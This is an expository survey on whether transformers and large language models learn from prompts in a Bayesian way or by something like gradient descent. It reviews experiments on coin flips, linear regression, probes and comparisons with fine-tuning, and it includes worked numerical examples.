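Researchers studying a large language model can still choose a family of tasks and calculate the generalizing predictor for it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After every flip, it compared each model's probability of heads with (1 + k)/(2 + n), where k is the number of heads in the n flips so far. The probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and those of the larger models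 often went too far towards 0 or 1.

The models may have overshot even though they estimated the coin's bias correctly. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that estimated the bias perfectly and always made that guess would also give heads a probability close to 1.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Every model whose starting expectations they measured leaned towards heads before seeing any flips. In one experiment, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The models adapted to the change faster than a predictor that weights all flips equally. Gupta and colleagues described this by multiplying the influence of every earlier flip by a factor γ after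 each new flip, which gives an effective memory of about 1/(1 − γ) flips. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, a memory of about eight flips, and 0.33 for OLMoE, a memory of about one and a half.

They conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from poor starting expectations. That is generous to OLMoE, since a predictor with such a short memory would never settle on a coin's fixed bias. But discounting old evidence is sensible when the subject is likely to change, as it often is in ordinary text. Dudley and colleagues could determine the ideal amount of discounting because they chose how often the task changed in training. No such standard exists for a large language model, so the same short memory could be a flaw in how it learns from context or a reasonable assumption learned from its training data.

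## Comparing the model with gradient descent and other learning algorithms

One way to test whether a model learns by reducing an error is to compare it with an algorithm known to do so. The two can match at three levels. They may have the same error curve, meaning the same average error after each number of examples. They may give the same prediction for every input. Or they may go through the same intermediate steps.

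A model and a learning algorithm can have the same error but give different answers. If the right answer is 10, a model that outputs 9 and an algorithm that outputs 11 have the same squared error. A model and an algorithm can also give the same answers by different methods, as when one person solves an equation by algebra and another by trial and improvement.

### The same error curve

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each prompt gave examples of a new random function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. They compared the model with least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples. Least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The researchers scaled the error so that always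 answering zero would score 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, and it stayed close to the error of least squares throughout.

Memorized functions can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million functions the model saw in training would have given an average error of about 0.2. A second test makes copying from similar examples an inadequate explanation too. Each input coordinate had the same sign in all the examples but a random sign in the query, so the query was seldom close to any example. The model's error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40, much better than a nearest-neighbour method. These errors are still about three and seven times the usual ones, so Garg and colleagues are too generous in describing the model as unaffected.

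The transformer and least squares share a flaw, which I find the most convincing similarity between them. When the outputs contain noise, least squares does unusually badly if there are about as many examples as input dimensions, because it can then fit the noise exactly. The transformer's error peaked similarly, although its training data contained no noise.

This kind of comparison requires a good algorithm to compare with. On decision trees, another transformer reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, while the best standard method tested reached 0.31. The transformer had evidently learned an effective method, but it is hard to tell from its error curve what that method was.

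*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives conditions under which least squares is the predictor with the lowest possible training loss. Noise-free linear functions with independent, normally distributed weights meet these conditions. Any model that learns this task well enough must therefore match least squares on prompts like those in training, whatever mechanism it uses.

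Unusual prompts are more informative. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers on functions of ten inputs, each averaging zero, then tested them with every average shifted by two or four standard deviations. The transformers did somewhat worse after the smaller shift and far worse after the larger one, although least squares would still have recovered the noise-free functions exactly. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, making the inputs three times larger raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58. The models in both studies had not learned a version of least squares that works on any data.

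### The same predictions

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared individual predictions. For two predictors A and B that see the same examples, they calculated

squared prediction difference = average of (A(x) − B(x))²

over many sets of examples and new inputs x. They also estimated the weights that the transformer behaved as if it had learned. To do this, they kept the examples fixed, collected the model's answers to many new inputs, and fitted a linear function to those answers.

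On noise-free functions of eight inputs, a 16-layer transformer differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour methods and a single pass of gradient descent matched the transformer much less closely.

The agreement is most informative when there are fewer than eight examples, because many functions then fit them perfectly. Suppose a function has two inputs, and the only example has inputs (1, 1) and output 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, but for the inputs (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and 1. The usual version of least squares picks (1, 1), because the squares of those weights have the smallest sum. The transformer's predictions consistently matched this version. With noisy outputs, they matched ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, with the right amount of shrinkage for the level of noise.

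The best-fitting algorithm changed with the depth of the model:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer if it runs long enough, but a formula can also give that answer directly. The deep models' predictions therefore don't show whether the models used gradient descent.

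### One gradient step is also a lookup

A small example shows what to look for inside a model. Suppose the context contains two examples, with input 1 and output 2, and input 2 and output 4. The query is 3. Let the internal model predict w·x, where w is a single weight, and let the error be half the sum of the squared differences:

E(w) = ½ · [(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²]

A gradient step of size η changes the weight to

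w + η · Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) · xᵢ

With w = 0 and η = 0.1, the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so the new weight is 1 and the prediction for the query is 3.0.

Linear attention gives the same number. It is a simplified form of attention that uses the scores as they are, without turning them into proportions. Let the score of each example be its input times the query, and let the head add up the outputs, weighted by these scores and by 0.1:

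0.1 · [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 · (6 + 24) = 3.0

As in the helicopter example, one gradient step starting from zero is also a lookup that weights each stored output by how similar its input is to the query, so finding such a step in a model does not rule out retrieval.

With more steps, the calculation needs something that isn't in the prompt:

| Steps | Weight | Remaining errors on the two examples | Prediction for 3 |
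|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| Very many | 2 | 0 and 0 | 6.0 |

The second step adds 0.1 · (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction. This is another lookup, but it uses the remaining errors, 1 and 2, instead of the original outputs, 2 and 4. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* shows how attention layers can do this. Each layer updates the examples as well as the query, replacing each example's output with its remaining error, and the next layer works on the result. Evidence that a model repeatedly corrects errors this way would support the comparison with gradient descent more strongly than evidence of a single step.

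The example also shows why failure on unusual inputs doesn't rule out gradient descent. Each step halves the distance between the weight and its correct value of 2. If the inputs and outputs were three times larger, the correct weight would still be 2, but one step of the same size would take the weight from 0 to 9, and the next would take it further away. A model that ran gradient descent with a step size suited to its training data would therefore fail on the larger numbers, even though least squares would still find the correct weight.

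A model can also get the final answer without correcting errors. Dividing the query by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 = 5, gives 0.6. A single lookup then gives 2 × (1 × 0.6) + 4 × (2 × 0.6) = 6.0, the least-squares answer. When each input has several components, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix. Researchers call this preconditioning. The result minimizes the error, but no step measures the error, so whether this counts as optimization is partly a matter of definition.

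### The same steps inside small models

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* compared a single layer of linear attention, trained on linear functions, with one gradient step of tuned size. Their predictions were almost identical. After a simple correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with weights constructed by hand to perform the gradient step gave a layer with the same loss as either. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on larger inputs. When the researchers applied the layer repeatedly with a smaller step size, its error fell exactly as it did with repeated gradient steps. This is strong evidence that the layer had learned a gradient step, but in a one-layer model that step is also a lookup that weights each example's output by the similarity of its input to the query.

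Transformers with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs before each step. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the transformation reduces this imbalance. If the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a transformation of strength 0.1 changes these sums to 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8.

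For a model with five layers, the variant needed ten extra tuned numbers for this match, and averaging its weights with the trained ones raised the loss, so the evidence is weaker than for one layer. The match was also less close in models with standard attention.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* extended the comparison to standard transformers that learned to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest task, each item was a list of numbers, and a hidden linear rule, different for each sequence, determined each item from the one before it. To estimate the rule, a model has to treat each pair of neighbouring items as an example of an input and its output.

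The researchers used probes, which are small decoders trained to read a particular quantity from a model's activations. They found that:

- after the first attention layer, a probe could recover the previous item from the current position, so the model had joined neighbouring items into pairs;
- in later layers, a probe could predict the next item more accurately the deeper the layer and the longer the context;
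- a probe could also recover the preconditioned input, the equivalent of 0.6 in the example above, with increasing accuracy in later layers.

The induction circuit also starts by joining neighbours, so this step does not distinguish fitting from copying. The gradual improvement in predicting the next item is consistent with repeated error correction, but any model that refines its answer from layer to layer would show it. The preconditioned input is more specific evidence of fitting, since a model that only copied the best match would have no obvious use for it. But a probe shows only that the activations contain a quantity, not that the model uses it.

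Akyürek and colleagues had faced the same problem. Their probes recovered the sum of inputs times outputs, which is 10 in the example, at around layer 7, and the least-squares weights at around layer 12. Their control was a transformer trained on a task in which the weights never changed, so the model had nothing to learn from the context. Probes recovered the sums much less accurately from this model, which suggests that the probes weren't computing the sums entirely on their own. But gradient descent and the least-squares formula both use that sum, so finding it doesn't favour either method.

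Interventions provide stronger evidence. In the 2023 study of mesa-optimization, the researchers replaced one standard attention layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the items contained enough numbers, this hardly changed the loss, except in the first layer. A head that copies a single best match must put nearly all its attention in one place, which linear attention can't do in general. The result is therefore evidence against best-match copying in the later layers of these models, but it is consistent with several ways of estimating a linear rule.

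The researchers also found that error fell with more context in three- and seven-layer transformers almost exactly as it did in three and seven steps of an algorithm that combines gradient descent with preconditioning. The agreement is more impressive because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to resemble the transformers. They had less success explaining the weights of deep models built only from linear attention. They could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, but found it hard to interpret the resulting formula as their proposed algorithm.

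Some of the best evidence comes from a mistake that models trained on sequences made when they were given ordinary examples in the order input, output, input, output. These models pair every item with the next one, so they also treat each output as if it led to the following, unrelated input. With n examples, this creates n − 1 false pairs. Least squares applied to the same mixture of true and false pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise in error before the improvement began. A model that only recognized the task would not be expected to make this mistake.

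A more direct test of error correction would change a remaining error inside the model. In the worked example, raising the second remaining error from 2 to 3 after the first step should raise the next prediction from 4.5 to 5.1. A model that looked up the original outputs again would not respond this way.

### What training is proven to produce

Even if some set of weights performs gradient descent, training may not produce it. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one layer of linear attention trained to predict sequences. They proved that the layer learns to perform exactly one step of gradient descent if training starts from a suitable point and the first item in each sequence meets certain statistical conditions. Independent random numbers with an average of zero meet these conditions, provided they aren't too prone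 to extreme values.

The resulting model can still fail to learn the task, even though it runs gradient descent. When the first items came from a normal distribution, its predictions averaged only a fifth of the correct value, no matter how long the context was. The model uses the same step size for all sequences, and that step stays small because a bigger one would overshoot on sequences with large starting values, which contribute most to the squared error.

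Zheng and colleagues also state that training will not generally produce plain gradient descent, but they prove this only for the case where every sequence starts with a list of ones. Simulations of that case suggested that the model learned preconditioned gradient descent instead. The theorem is therefore evidence against an exact match with the textbook algorithm, but much weaker evidence against optimization in a broader sense.

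### The dispute over language models

Researchers who say that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent may mean that reading examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model's own weights on them, or only that the model fits a much smaller internal model, as in the experiments on linear functions. Dai and colleagues reported similarities between prompting and fine-tuning in GPT-style models in 2023, and most of the dispute is about the first, stronger claim.

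*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) argues that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because it depends on the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it changes the weights, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, eight labelled news articles in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably.

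Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the order does matter if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' version did. Suppose both examples in the worked problem have the output 2, so no single weight fits them both. Gradient descent then predicts 1.56 for the query if it takes input 1 before input 2, and 1.68 in the opposite order.

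The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Shen and colleagues. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with two methods that can depend on example order, and found that prompting was still significantly more sensitive to order. This is reasonable evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to those forms of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small internal model. An ordinary language model processes each example without access to later ones, so even a circuit built to run several gradient steps could give results that depend on order.

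Shen and colleagues then compared how prompting and fine-tuning affect the model's predictions. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples, changing either all its weights or one part of a single layer. In the results they highlight, which used four examples from the news dataset, fine-tuning and prompting shared fewer of their ten most probable tokens than two prompts with the examples in different orders did. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also had little overlap, so the mismatch with prompting is weaker evidence than it seems that in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

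After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues report that prompting achieved comparable accuracy with far fewer examples. They suggest that the examples in a prompt may help the model identify a task it has already learned.

Another objection is that the hand-constructed weights look nothing like those of a real language model. In one construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would be zero, and LLaMA has far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is weaker, because *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* points out that only certain products of these matrices have to match the construction. Two matrices with few zeros can have a product that is almost all zeros.

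Deutch and colleagues have their own evidence against the stronger claim. They repeated Dai and colleagues' comparison with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. For each dataset, they measured how examples in the prompt changed the model's activations, how fine-tuning on the same examples changed them, and whether the two changes pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means no relation. They then did the same with a model that had never been trained:

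| Dataset | Outputs of attention layers, trained | Outputs of attention layers, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

An untrained model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it has to gradient descent must come from the architecture or the measure. For the outputs of the attention layers, the trained model was no more similar overall than the untrained one. For the attention scores, the trained model was clearly ahead on SST-5 and Subj, so Deutch and colleagues' claim that untrained models do at least as well doesn't hold there.

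They also found a flaw in the original measure, which rescaled the activations before calculating how they had changed. With that rescaling, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25, which is higher than the trained model's average of 0.19.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in the direction information flows. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer has only the results of the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a form of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own provisional prediction. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These figures are still low, and they may have risen only because the new method makes larger changes.

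Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that prompting a language model isn't equivalent to fine-tuning it. These experiments mostly leave open the separate question of whether language models fit small internal models to their prompts.

### When any context counts as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a transformer is equivalent to a change in its weights. Suppose an attention layer outputs a at the query when there is no context, and a + δ when there is. The next layer multiplies this output by its weights W. The same result would come from leaving out the context and changing the weights:

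W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W·δ·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

If these were single numbers, with W = 2, a = 3 and δ = 1.5, ΔW = 1 would make both sides equal 9. The model never calculates this change. The equivalent change grows with the context, and the researchers show that each addition can be written as a step of gradient descent.

The identity can't be evidence that the model learns, by optimization or otherwise, because it holds for any context and any weights, whether or not the model learns. It applies to a prompt of random words, an untrained model, and a head that only copies.

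The same is true of the gradient steps, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. If a weight goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4, one can describe the changes as gradient steps of size 1 on the losses −2w and 3w, but only by choosing those losses after seeing the changes. A loss is evidence of optimization only if it measures something about the task, such as errors on the examples.

Comparing the equivalent weight changes with those from fine-tuning can show whether the model learns in a similar way, because the two need not match. In a transformer trained on linear functions, Dherin and colleagues found that the equivalent changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and that the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues' results suggest that such a comparison should include an untrained model. The equivalent change also differs from one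 query to the next, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. For a one-layer model, however, a single change approximated the separate ones and also worked on new queries.

These experiments did not involve language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to a more realistic transformer but leaves models trained on language to future work.

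In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) tested several large language models on prompts whose examples were generated outputs, each with a quality score. They also proved that, under simplifying conditions, attention can carry out a calculation similar to policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the experiments, the models' new outputs shifted towards the high-scoring examples, and attention to an example correlated strongly with its score.

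This shows that the models used the scores, but it is weak evidence that they used them the way policy gradient does. A model would produce the same pattern if it had learned from ordinary text that high scores mean good work and then imitated the best examples. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the scores by known amounts and checking whether the outputs shift as much as policy gradient predicts.
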